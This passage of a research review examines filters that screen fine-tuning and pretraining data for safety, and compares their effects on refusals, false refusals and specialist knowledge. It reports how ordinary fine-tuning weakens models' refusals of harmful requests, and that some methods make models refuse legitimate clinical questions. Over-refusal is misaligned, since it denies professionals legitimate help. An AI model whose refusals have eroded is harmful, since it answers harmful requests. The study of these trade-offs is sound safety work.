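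Many specialists fine-tune a model because it is too cautious in their field, but the formula scores the examples that do most to correct over-refusal as the most dangerous in the dataset. If the poison centre's model had refused both questions, its own answers might have projected at −0.8 instead of 0.4. The long reply would then score 2.9 and the single line 1.4, and the filter would remove both.

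That effect could be smaller in practice, because DataShield uses the activations at the last token of each request in place of the model's own answer, which would be slow to generate. To check this substitution, Zhang and colleagues calculated average scores for several sets of answers, some compliant and some refusing, and compared them with compliance ratings from GPT-4. The correlation was above 0.9 for all three models, but it was between averages, and the answers in two of the datasets were stock phrases of acceptance or refusal. The result shows that the score can distinguish agreeing from refusing, but it is little evidence that a helpful answer scoring 1.7 is riskier than one scoring 1.1.

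Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by fine-tuning three models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, which the filter ranks as safest. The models then answered between 0% and 1.5% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 test, compared with between 9.5% and 12.75% before fine-tuning. The ranking evidently works for large batches, even if the score of any single example is unreliable.

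### How much safety the filters provide

A provider would normally keep most of a customer's dataset, so the more realistic test is to remove the worst examples and train on the rest. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly, another general instruction dataset. They removed the 2,000 with the highest scores from each and fine-tuned on the remaining 8,000. They then measured the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, whose requests concern malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. The creators of the test chose these subjects because fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer such requests. All figures are percentages:

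| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | Bi-Anchoring | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 52.00 | 39.50 | 32.50 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 71.50 | 50.25 | 47.00 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 17.75 | 15.00 | 14.25 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 78.50 | 62.50 | 60.00 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 60.25 | 34.75 | 26.75 |
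| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 56.50 | 52.25 | 51.25 |

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on unfiltered Alpaca data raised its attack success rate from 11.00% to 61.75%. Filtering the data with LARF lowered the rate to 39.50%, which undid 44% of the rise, and filtering with DataShield lowered it to 32.50%, which undid 58%. Even with DataShield, the model answered about three times as many harmful requests as it had before fine-tuning. The worst result was for Llama 3 on Dolly, where the rate was still 60.00% after DataShield had removed a fifth of the data.

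Training on fewer examples could explain some of the improvement, and the researchers did not run a control that removed 2,000 examples at random. But it is probably not the main explanation, because GradSafe, another filter in the comparison, removed the same number of examples and reduced the rate for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca only to 58.25%.

The ranking of the filters is less certain than the benefit of filtering. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each condition, with no range. When Cao and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with three random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples, the share of harmful requests answered differed by a median of 5 points and in one case by 26. DataShield's 7-point lead over LARF for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca could therefore partly be chance, although DataShield was ahead in all six rows. The table also seems to contain at least one copying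 error, because Llama 3 with Bi-Anchoring and Qwen2.5 with no filter have exactly the same scores on all three safety tests for Dolly.

Other researchers found similar but smaller effects. The filter that Reddy and colleagues built lowered the attack success rate from 38% to 30% for a small Llama model and from 48% to 41% for a small Olmo model, under an automated attack that is harder to resist than a plain request. Li and colleagues tested LARF on three larger models fine-tuned on medical questions. Compared with removing examples at random, it lowered the rate by 0.75 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 6 points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The first two differences are too small to justify deleting a customer's data.

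Guo and colleagues doubt that selecting examples can solve the problem. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by how closely each one's gradient resembled that of harmful training data, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 on the 100 least similar. The models still answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on 100 random examples. The researchers conclude that avoiding the worst examples helps, but that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to weaken refusals.

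This test probably made filters look less effective than they are. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the ranking used only harmful examples as a reference, and He and colleagues had already found that such a ranking fails to identify the safest data. Guo and colleagues also updated all of the model's weights. When they used LoRA, a common technique that needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of additional weights, 100 random Alpaca examples did not weaken the standard Llama 3.1 at all, though 5,000 examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 44.8%. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA throughout. Still, nobody in this debate claims that filtering is sufficient. Li and colleagues say that removing data cannot fully prevent the damage and recommend combining filtering with safer training methods.

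### Removing a fifth of any dataset

A filter that removes the highest-scoring 20% of every dataset does so whether or not training on the full dataset would have weakened the model's refusals.

Fine-tuning on some datasets leaves refusals mostly intact. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight models three times each on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Across the 24 runs, the largest rise in the share of harmful requests answered was about 4 percentage points. For Gemma 3, a model from Google, the share fell from 7.3% to between 1.7% and 4.2%. Each run used 1,600 training examples, so a filter that removes a fixed 20% of examples would have deleted 320 of them, even though training on all 1,600 weakened refusals little or not at all.

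A fifth is not enough for other datasets, such as Dolly. Zhang and colleagues note that a fixed share sometimes leaves the model much less safe than before fine-tuning. The right share also depends on the model. Unfiltered Alpaca raised the attack success rate by 11 points for Llama 3 and by about 51 points for Llama 3.1. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, GSM8K weakened refusals by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 but did not weaken them in the other seven models.

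The 20% figure is a convention rather than a measurement of how many examples weaken refusals. Zhang and colleagues took it from earlier work, including LARF, and Li and colleagues had taken it from an older filter called SEAL. Reddy and colleagues released a public tool that lets users choose a different share or filter only part of the dataset. The tool's data could also support removing only the examples whose closest match among the unsafe answers belongs to a particular category of harm. Reddy and colleagues suggest, but do not report testing, that developers of a medical assistant could remove only examples whose closest match endangers public health. This would reduce deletions, but it might also concentrate them on clinical material.

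A provider could instead use a fixed threshold, which might remove nothing from a harmless dataset. But it would need to know what a given score means for a given model. Reddy and colleagues use their scores only to rank examples, and say that the size of a score doesn't need to be meaningful or comparable between models. DataShield's zero point has a clear meaning, but its formula doesn't show how far above zero an example must score before it does any harm. To set a threshold, a provider would have to fine-tune each of its models on datasets with different scores and measure the results.

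It might be simpler to check first whether a dataset needs filtering. Cao and colleagues examined some of their models after 200 of the 1,600 training examples. In seven of the eight models, the change just before the answer already distinguished the runs that would end with weaker refusals from those that would not. A provider could do a short trial run on a customer's data, take the same measurement and apply a filter only if it had dropped. The provider would need a separate standard for each model, because a drop that meant weaker refusals in one model was harmless in another.

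### Adding refusals instead of deleting answers

If a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests, developers may be able to restore its refusals without deleting any training examples. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on 100 harmless examples, which badly weakened their refusals. Training the models on ten examples of safe behaviour then reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Fifty safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples.

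This would be a much better trade-off for the poison centre than a filter, because the centre could keep its long answer on overdoses while the provider added a few dozen refusals of plainly harmful requests. Other abilities mostly suffered little. Llama 3.1's scores on three tests of knowledge and reading changed by less than 4 points in all but one case, where a reading score fell by 10.6 points.

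But those tests don't measure whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of 0%, and safety fine-tuning is known to cause over-refusal. Before choosing this method over a filter, a provider would need to check that the added refusals had not taught the model to refuse questions from the poison centre's doctors.

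## What refusal-based filters discard from specialist datasets

The traits that high-scoring examples share determine what a refusal-based filter removes from a specialist dataset. Researchers have described these traits in general datasets, mainly in terms of length, format and type of question.

### What the flagged examples look like

Li and colleagues examined the 1,000 Alpaca examples that their filter, LARF, ranked as most damaging to each of three models. More than half were point-by-point answers, and they were much longer than average:

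| Alpaca examples | Point-by-point answers per 1,000 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 276 | 138 |
| Ranked highest for Llama 3 | 516 | 354 |
| Ranked highest for Llama 3.1 | 872 | 349 |
| Ranked highest for Qwen2.5 | 558 | 333 |
| Ranked lowest, all three models | 4 to 5 | 26 to 48 |

High-ranking answers were also longer than average in the four other datasets that Li and colleagues tested. In PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, these answers averaged 82 to 93 tokens, compared with 54 for the whole dataset. The researchers suggest that models usually refuse harmful requests in a few words, and that training on long, structured answers disrupts this pattern. An earlier study by He and colleagues found many lists, bullet points and maths problems among the examples that Bi-Anchoring selected.

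Zhang and colleagues looked at question types in Dolly, whose examples carry labels such as "brainstorming" and "classification". Open questions and brainstorming were much more common among the 1,000 examples that DataShield ranked highest. Classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied text dominated the lowest 1,000. The low-ranking examples include a question about whether cats have wings. The high-ranking ones include a request for views on parenting and, less innocently, an explanation of how to fake a fever to get out of school.

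The gradient-based filter that Reddy and colleagues ran on Tulu 3 fits this pattern less closely. The examples it removed were clearly shorter than those it kept in six of the 11 major collections and longer in only two. The researchers think it may tend to remove direct answers, whatever their length. In one coding collection, it removed high-level discussions of software architecture at 1.75 times the usual rate, including a request for a "detailed, sequential guide" to building a resilient cloud service. The researchers found no clear pattern in many of the collections and stress that the patterns they did find are only suggestive.

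### Which professional material is at risk

None of these studies sorted the flagged examples by profession, so the risk to specialist data is inferred from the format of the flagged examples. Much professional guidance has the traits that LARF and DataShield rank highly. A treatment protocol lists tests and doses in order, an incident-response plan gives the steps for isolating an infected computer and preserving the evidence, and a lawyer's letter of advice usually answers an open question at length.

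Filters seem much less likely to remove other professional data. Assigning billing codes to patient notes, sorting security alerts and finding the termination date in a contract are closed tasks with short answers. A filter could therefore leave most of a customer's dataset intact and still remove the part that contains advice.

Suppose a hospital uploads 8,000 short extractions from patient notes and 2,000 long answers about treatment. If the filter ranked every long answer above every extraction, removing the highest-ranked 20% of the dataset would delete all the treatment answers. Real rankings don't separate the two types so completely, but if long answers tended to score higher, the hospital would still lose more than 20% of its treatment answers.

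Reddy and colleagues come closest to measuring removal by field, giving rates for each part of Tulu 3. Their filter removed 21.3% of the science tasks, barely more than the 20% it removed overall. This is some evidence that scientific vocabulary alone doesn't make an example score highly. But many of these tasks involve extracting or summarising information from research papers, so the figure is a poor guide to how the filter treats open-ended clinical advice.

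A content-based filter wouldn't necessarily treat professional advice any better. The safety judge that Reddy and colleagues used had instructions to penalize medical, legal and financial advice. Detailed advice that could lead to harm scored 4 out of 5, the same as slurs and extremist beliefs. Most dosing instructions could lead to harm if followed for the wrong patient, so a strict judge could give a hospital's most useful examples a 4.

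Security data often contains insecure code, which poses a different problem. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could distinguish 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 similar secure ones. With an already misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. With the ordinary version, this happened 43.1% of the time, slightly less often than chance. For a Qwen coding model, the figures were 60.4% with the misaligned version and 55.2% with the ordinary one.

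A provider would normally score a customer's data with an ordinary model, so this kind of filter probably wouldn't single out a security team's examples of vulnerable code. For the same reason, it could miss a dataset that causes misalignment. Telling the two apart matters because the earlier research found no misalignment when the insecure code was clearly for teaching.

### LARF's test on medical, coding and maths data

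Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how filtering affects specialist fine-tuning. They took 10,000 examples each from PubMedQA, the programming dataset Magicoder and the maths dataset MetaMath. They used LARF to remove the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from each set, then fine-tuned three models on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models after removing 2,000 examples at random, and averaged three such runs.

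They measured usefulness with a test in the same field, and safety with the harmful requests in DirectHarm4. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer its highest harmfulness rating. In each pair of percentages below, the result for random removal comes first and the result for LARF second:

| Dataset and model | Score on the field's test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, Llama 3 | 76.5 → 76.8 | 29.25 → 28.75 |
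| PubMedQA, Llama 3.1 | 76.5 → 76.8 | 11.00 → 10.25 |
| PubMedQA, Qwen2.5 | 75.7 → 75.2 | 25.75 → 20.50 |
| Magicoder, Llama 3 | 53.05 → 53.05 | 28.00 → 22.00 |
| Magicoder, Llama 3.1 | 62.50 → 62.80 | 14.50 → 10.25 |
| Magicoder, Qwen2.5 | 71.95 → 72.56 | 37.50 → 31.50 |
| MetaMath, Llama 3 | 21.22 → 21.34 | 18.75 → 18.00 |
| MetaMath, Llama 3.1 | 28.36 → 29.02 | 14.50 → 14.50 |
| MetaMath, Qwen2.5 | 36.77 → 36.74 | 26.25 → 25.50 |

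Li and colleagues report that every method stayed within 1% of random removal, and conclude that filtering does not reduce usefulness. LARF stayed within that range, with a largest change of 0.66 points, but Bi-Anchoring lowered Llama 3's coding score by 1.83 points and raised Qwen2.5's by the same amount. Each of those changes amounts to three of the coding test's 164 problems and could easily be chance.

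Filtering the medical data improved safety only slightly for two of the three models. On DirectHarm4's 400 requests, Llama 3 gave two fewer harmful answers, Llama 3.1 gave three fewer, and Qwen2.5 gave 21 fewer. Filtering the programming data helped more consistently, reducing the rate of harmful answers by between 4.25 and 6 percentage points in all three models.

The medical result is weak evidence that a hospital could lose a fifth of its training data without harm. Models answer PubMedQA's test questions with yes, no or maybe, but the answers in the training data average 54 tokens. A filter that removes the longest explanations could make a model worse at explaining a finding without changing its score. The dataset also contains very little of the material that seems most at risk. Only about 1.5 in every 1,000 answers are written point by point, compared with 276 in Alpaca.

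The comparison also limits the result, because both versions of each model were trained with 2,000 of the 10,000 examples removed, one set chosen by LARF and the other at random. The test shows that LARF's selection did no more damage than a random one, but not how much the models would have gained from all 10,000 examples, or whether fine-tuning improved their medical scores at all. It included no legal or security dataset, and Magicoder covers programming in general.

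Reddy and colleagues ran a second medical test with exam questions from MedQA. Their three smallest models scored between 19% and 28%, close to guessing, so those scores are almost useless for judging the effect of filtering. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 45.1% after training on all of Tulu 3 and 45.9% after training on the filtered version. But Tulu 3 is a general dataset, and most of the model's medical knowledge presumably came from pretraining. The result suggests that filtering general data does little harm to medical knowledge, but not that filtering a hospital's own guidance would be equally harmless.

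### Do filtered models refuse more legitimate requests?

A filter that removes helpful answers could make a model safer by making it less likely to answer requests of any kind. This is a reasonable worry because Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama 3 on the examples with the lowest DataShield scores made it safer than it had been before fine-tuning. Its attack success rate fell from 12.75% to 1.50% with examples from Alpaca and to 2.00% with examples from Dolly.

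One possible explanation is that some of the lowest-scoring examples are themselves refusals, which would score low on compliance. When He and colleagues worked with the same two datasets, they first removed examples containing phrases such as "I cannot provide guidance". Zhang and colleagues do not describe a similar step. Another possibility is that training on very short answers to closed questions makes a model more reserved in general. In either case, the model might also have refused more questions from nurses or security analysts.

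Neither filter's developers checked whether it discards legitimate specialist data. Zhang and colleagues used XSTest, a set of questions designed to detect over-refusal, only to confirm that their scores tracked compliance. Li and colleagues used their 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions only to choose which layer of the model LARF should read. A provider would normally remove the highest-scoring examples instead of training only on the lowest, which could have a much weaker effect.

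Reddy and colleagues did test for over-refusal, using OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The table shows the percentage that each model refused after training on different versions of Tulu 3. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard error of between 0.8 and 5.8 points:

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Safety judge | Bi-Anchoring | Their own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
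| Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.3 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.9 | 61.6 | 70.0 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 49.5 | 47.7 | 57.3 | 47.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 66.5 |

The refusal-based filter changed the refusal rate by less than 4 points in every model compared with training on all the data, and lowered it in three of the four. The safety judge looks worse, since it raised the rate by 7.8 points in Olmo 2 and 4.9 points in the larger Llama. On this evidence, a refusal-based filter can make a model safer without making it noticeably more cautious.

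Three of the four models refused harmless requests more often after the refusal-based filter removed training examples than after the same number were removed at random. The differences ranged from 2.7 to 5.5 points. Most of them could be due to chance, but the largest, for the small Llama model, probably isn't.

The result also may not hold for a hospital's data. Tulu 3 includes two large collections of safety training examples, and the filter removed about 40% of each, including a plain refusal of an illegal request. Removing refusals should make a model less cautious, while removing helpful answers should make it more cautious, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. A hospital's dataset would probably contain few refusals, which would leave only the second effect. Nobody has yet filtered a set of real clinical, legal or security answers and then tested the model on legitimate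 questions from the same field.

### Does specialist fine-tuning weaken refusals?

Deleting professional data for safety makes sense only if training on it would weaken a model's refusals. The evidence suggests that the data's format matters more than its field. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on Alpaca weakened refusals by at least 10 points in all 21 runs across seven models. Dolly did so in 18 runs and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca in 15. All three datasets consist of instructions followed by helpful answers. Training on the exam questions in MedQA had little or no effect on refusals.

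*RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a safer fine-tuning method, reports that Llama 3.1 refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after standard fine-tuning on MedQA. In contrast, Cao and colleagues had found that the same model answered no more than 1.4% of them. Longer training, or training on full explanations instead of short exam answers, could explain the gap. Providers shouldn't assume that a dataset is safe or unsafe just because it is medical.

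Finished medical models also vary in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical version was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The study concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety but does not do so automatically.

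A general safety test can also miss the requests that matter most in a professional setting. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested medical, legal and financial models that other developers built from Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The legal version of Llama 2 refused all 100 requests in a general test but answered 17% of 201 harmful legal requests. The medical version also refused every general request but answered about 29% of the harmful medical ones. The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so some of this weakness may predate it. The results are still a good reason to test a specialist model on harmful requests from its own field before deciding whether its training data needs filtering.

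There is no comparable evidence for security data. Training on Code-Alpaca weakened refusals in most runs, but that dataset covers ordinary programming. Incident reports and malware analyses could have a larger or smaller effect.

### What providers already screen

Fine-tuning providers screen customers' data for a simpler reason, to stop people from deliberately training a model to be harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI moderates fine-tuning data for GPT-4o to catch explicitly harmful examples. Because this filtering is based on content, the main risk to professional customers is that exploit code or a victim's statement looks explicitly harmful out of context. The study does not report how often this happens.

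The papers on LARF, DataShield and the Tulu 3 filter present their methods as useful to providers, but none names a provider that uses one on customers' data. The losses described above are therefore a risk of adopting these filters, and have not been shown to cause problems in current commercial models.

The case that ordinary moderation cannot find examples that weaken refusals is weaker than the LARF and DataShield papers suggest. Zhang and colleagues ranked the Dolly dataset with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated least safe, Llama 3 answered 82.50% of the requests in DirectHarm4, compared with 37.00% after training on 1,000 random examples. The figure was 81.50% for LARF's selection and 91.00% for DataShield's.

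A content classifier can evidently find many of the damaging examples if a provider uses it to rank a whole dataset. But moderation normally removes only examples that score above a threshold, and most of these 1,000 would probably score below it. Llama Guard was also much worse than DataShield at identifying safe data. Training on the 1,000 Dolly examples Llama Guard rated safest produced an attack success rate of 66.75%, compared with 2.00% for the examples DataShield chose.

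### Alternatives to deleting examples

The simplest alternative is to delete less. Reddy and colleagues tried several removal budgets on the small Llama model. Its attack success rate was 38.0% with no filtering, 35.0% after removing 5% of the data, 33.7% after removing 10% and 30.3% after removing 20%. At 40% it rose to 39.0%, slightly above the unfiltered rate. Removing 10% gave a little over half the improvement of removing 20%, while deleting half as many examples. For a customer with irreplaceable data, that could be a better compromise than the conventional 20%.

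A provider could also keep a suspect example but give it less weight, so that it changes the model less. This should suit rare professional material, since the model would still train on it. SEAL, an earlier method, trains a separate model to rank examples higher when they are consistent with safety. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used SEAL's ranking to delete 2,000 examples in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether lower weights would work better. SEAL is also slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 hours on two graphics processors to rank 10,000 examples.

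Another option is to train on all the data while limiting how the model's weights can change. *RefusalGuard* does this by protecting the internal structure that supports refusals. It preserved refusals better than standard fine-tuning on MedQA but scored slightly lower on the medical task. A hospital using this method would keep all its data, though the model might learn less from each example.

Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning, as in the experiments where a few dozen safety examples restored refusals. Chhabra and colleagues propose a repair called SPECTRA that needs no further training. They first find the refusal direction in the original model, meaning the direction in its activations that best separates refusing from answering. They then edit the weights of one layer in the fine-tuned model so that its output changes as follows:

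*h*′ = *h* + *βr*, where *β* = *α* (*r* · *Πh*)

- *h* is the layer's output before the edit, and *h*′ is the output after it.
- *r* is the refusal direction.
- *Πh* is the part of the output that lies in the directions most active when the model processes harmful requests.
- *α* is a fixed number that sets the strength of the edit.

If a request produces little activity in those directions, *β* is close to zero and the model behaves almost as before. If it produces a lot, the edit pushes the model towards refusing. Chhabra and colleagues compared this with SafeMERGE, which blends some layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safer one. They measured false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca:

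| Model | Harmful requests in its field answered before SPECTRA | After SPECTRA | Change in false refusals, SPECTRA | Change in false refusals, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points | +14.4 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points | +19.1 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points | +13.7 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points | +11.2 points |
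| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points | +16.4 points |

SPECTRA made all five models safer in their own fields without using any data from those fields. The medical models' scores on two tests of medical knowledge did not change, and the legal model gained about 1 point on one legal task and lost about 2 on another. SafeMERGE would be a poor choice for most professionals because it made the models refuse many more ordinary requests.

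Alpaca is too easy a test of false refusals, since few of its instructions sound dangerous. A toxicologist's question about a lethal dose could produce some of the same activity in a model as a harmful request, and SPECTRA would then push the model to refuse it. Cao and colleagues found evidence of this overlap in other models. Their probes, applied just before the answer, where a model's tendency to refuse is most visible, flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. A provider would need to test SPECTRA on real clinical questions that sound dangerous before using it on a hospital's model.

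Human review could protect the most valuable examples without changing the training method. If a filter flagged 2,000 of a customer's 10,000 examples, checking each for one minute would take about 33 hours. A pharmacist could mark the correct answers that contain information found nowhere else in the dataset. The provider could keep those answers, add safety examples to compensate, and test the finished model on both harmful and legitimate medical requests.

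## Removing weapons-related science from pretraining data

A model that never learned how to grow a dangerous virus can't explain it, even to a user who gets past its refusals. Developers who want this protection have to filter pretraining data, because a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. But biological and chemical weapons rely on the same science as vaccines, antidotes and infection control, so a filter meant to remove material about weapons can easily remove medical material too.

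In August 2025, O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. separately reported training models from scratch with and without weapons-related text. Both found that filtering out this text lowered scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, but had little effect on general tests. Those general tests don't reliably show whether a virologist or toxicologist would notice the missing knowledge.

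### The Deep Ignorance word list and classifier

O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can fine-tune such a model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. The researchers trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web pages. The last 50 billion, in a final phase called annealing, included far more scientific papers and question-and-answer text.

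O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They started with 24,453 papers that the developers of WMDP had labelled as covering knowledge that could be relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and to check that each term was relevant to the risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, but kept any term with at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, so a term could stay on the list even if it appeared more often in ordinary biology.

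A random sample of 100 terms from the list includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "herpes simplex virus type 1" and the HIV drug "elvitegravir". Two listed terms were enough to flag a document, so the filter would flag a clinic's page about HIV treatment that mentioned elvitegravir and herpes simplex virus type 1.

The word list flagged 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million, and passed the rest. To reduce false positives, the researchers trained a classifier to review the flagged documents. Human experts had labelled about 37% of its 198,184 training examples. The rest were web pages labelled by a language model and papers that an AI had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams.

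For the two main filtered models, however, the researchers did not run the classifier on the first 500 billion tokens. They removed every document the word list flagged in that phase. The models differ only in how the researchers filtered the final phase, which was one eleventh of the training. The "strong" filter again removed everything the word list flagged, which was 9.36% of the documents. The "weak" filter removed only the 4.96% that the classifier also rejected, and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

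### What the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues looked at a small number of the documents that the weak filter removed from the final phase. Most of the removed documents were research papers or web pages, and the papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. Besides the two Wikipedia pages on basketball and antibiotics, the researchers printed two random examples from each of five sources:

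| Source | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease | Blood cells from patients with hepatitis B |
| Web pages | Transplant rejection in mice | Oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic |
| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | A problem in sequencing RNA from single cells | Protecting software against reverse engineering |
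| FLAN, a set of language tasks | French translations, including one on drought monitoring | Summarising an article on Ebola and other viruses |
| Camel, a set of science questions and answers | Protein levels and the progression of prostate cancer | Modifying amoxicillin to overcome resistance |

Six of these ten documents are about diseases or their treatment, and three have nothing to do with biology. None contains instructions for making a weapon, but the filter targeted background knowledge, so that alone doesn't make their removal an error. O'Brien and colleagues say that the Stack Exchange removals were mostly false positives and that a common mistake was removing news about the social and economic effects of Covid-19. The classifier probably misclassified the translation tasks because its training data was all in English.

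The examples can't give an error rate for the whole filter because the researchers sampled each source equally, although research papers and web pages accounted for the vast majority of removals. The examples do suggest that the weak filter typically removed ordinary medical papers, and every example had failed both the word list and the classifier. The documents removed from the first phase of the two main models' training had failed only the word list.

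### What the models lost

O'Brien and colleagues tested each model on the biology part of WMDP in two ways. In one, the model chose from four options, and the researchers left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. In the other, the model saw only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers it considered most likely. Guessing would score 25% on either. They also used MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects from law to biology. All scores are percentages:

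| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | WMDP, with options | WMDP, without options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Word list | Word list (strong filter) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 |

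Without answer options, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With options, the weak filter halved the model's advantage over guessing, from about 18 points to 9. On the full set of multiple-choice questions, including those that are easy to guess, the score fell from 52.79% to 41.16%, so the model kept 58% of its advantage over guessing. The filter evidently removed a lot of knowledge, but the estimate of how much depends on the test.

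Both filters lowered the MMLU score slightly, the strong filter by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. Differences this small mean little with only one model per condition. The paper also reports two scores for the unfiltered model, 44.92% in one table and 45.70% in another. The version with the classifier in both phases kept more of the flagged documents than the weak-filter model but scored slightly lower.

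For general biology, O'Brien and colleagues combined MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They show the scores as bars on a chart, without numbers, and describe the effect of filtering on general abilities as minor. They left virology and medical genetics out of the biology score because those subjects overlap with WMDP, and also left them out of their score for the remaining 53 subjects. This is a reasonable way to separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge, but neither score covers the two medical subjects that the filter was most likely to damage.

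O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. The results support that conclusion for general knowledge but not for infectious-disease medicine, which the tests barely covered. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

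### Anthropic's CBRN filter

Chen and colleagues filtered text related to all CBRN weapons, so their experiment covers chemistry and physics as well as biology. They had no labelled documents for comparing their six detection methods, so they created some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the harmful documents, a version of the model without safety training answered questions from WMDP. For the harmless ones, the ordinary model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

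Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what counted as harmful, did best on these documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, did nearly as well, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.96, so Chen and colleagues used it to score every document. They used it alone because adding a list of names associated with weapons brought no consistent benefit and the larger model had failed as a second check on real text.

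To compare harmful and harmless knowledge on the same scale, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

relative score = (accuracy with the filter − 25) / (accuracy without the filter − 25)

A relative score of 1 means that the filter made no difference. At the chosen threshold, the WMDP score was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. These scores are 8.7 and 5.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so the relative score is 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67. The 2.9-point drop is well outside the margin of error of 0.4 points on each figure. Scores did not drop significantly on any of the tests of harmless abilities, which covered prose, computer code, maths, MMLU as a whole and its chemistry and biology questions.

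Lower thresholds removed more text and reduced harmful knowledge further, but Chen and colleagues observed that overly aggressive filtering did the most damage in chemistry and biology, so they used those subjects to choose between filters. This is direct evidence that a weapons filter damages neighbouring sciences first, which makes an average over all subjects a poor measure of collateral loss.

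The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a relative score of 0.58 on the full set of multiple-choice questions, not far below Anthropic's 0.67. The comparison is rough because the models, the data and the range of weapons differed. But when the model could see the answer options, neither filter came close to eliminating the knowledge that WMDP measures.

### What these experiments could miss

Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that the samples contained the CBRN information they wanted to remove. This is the right way to look for false positives, and the result is reassuring, especially compared with the examples from *Deep Ignorance*. However, the researchers don't report how many documents they read, who read them or what share had been flagged correctly. They also don't report what share of the pretraining data the filter removed, so nobody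 can estimate how many legitimate papers it removed.

Their artificial documents are another weakness. The harmless ones were answers to MMLU questions, so the test measured whether the classifiers would keep textbook science. Chen and colleagues then used MMLU again to check whether the trained models had lost any science. A filter that kept textbook explanations but removed clinical toxicology could pass both tests. A poison centre's treatment protocol doesn't resemble an MMLU answer and probably doesn't resemble an answer about weapons, and the published results don't show how the classifier would score it.

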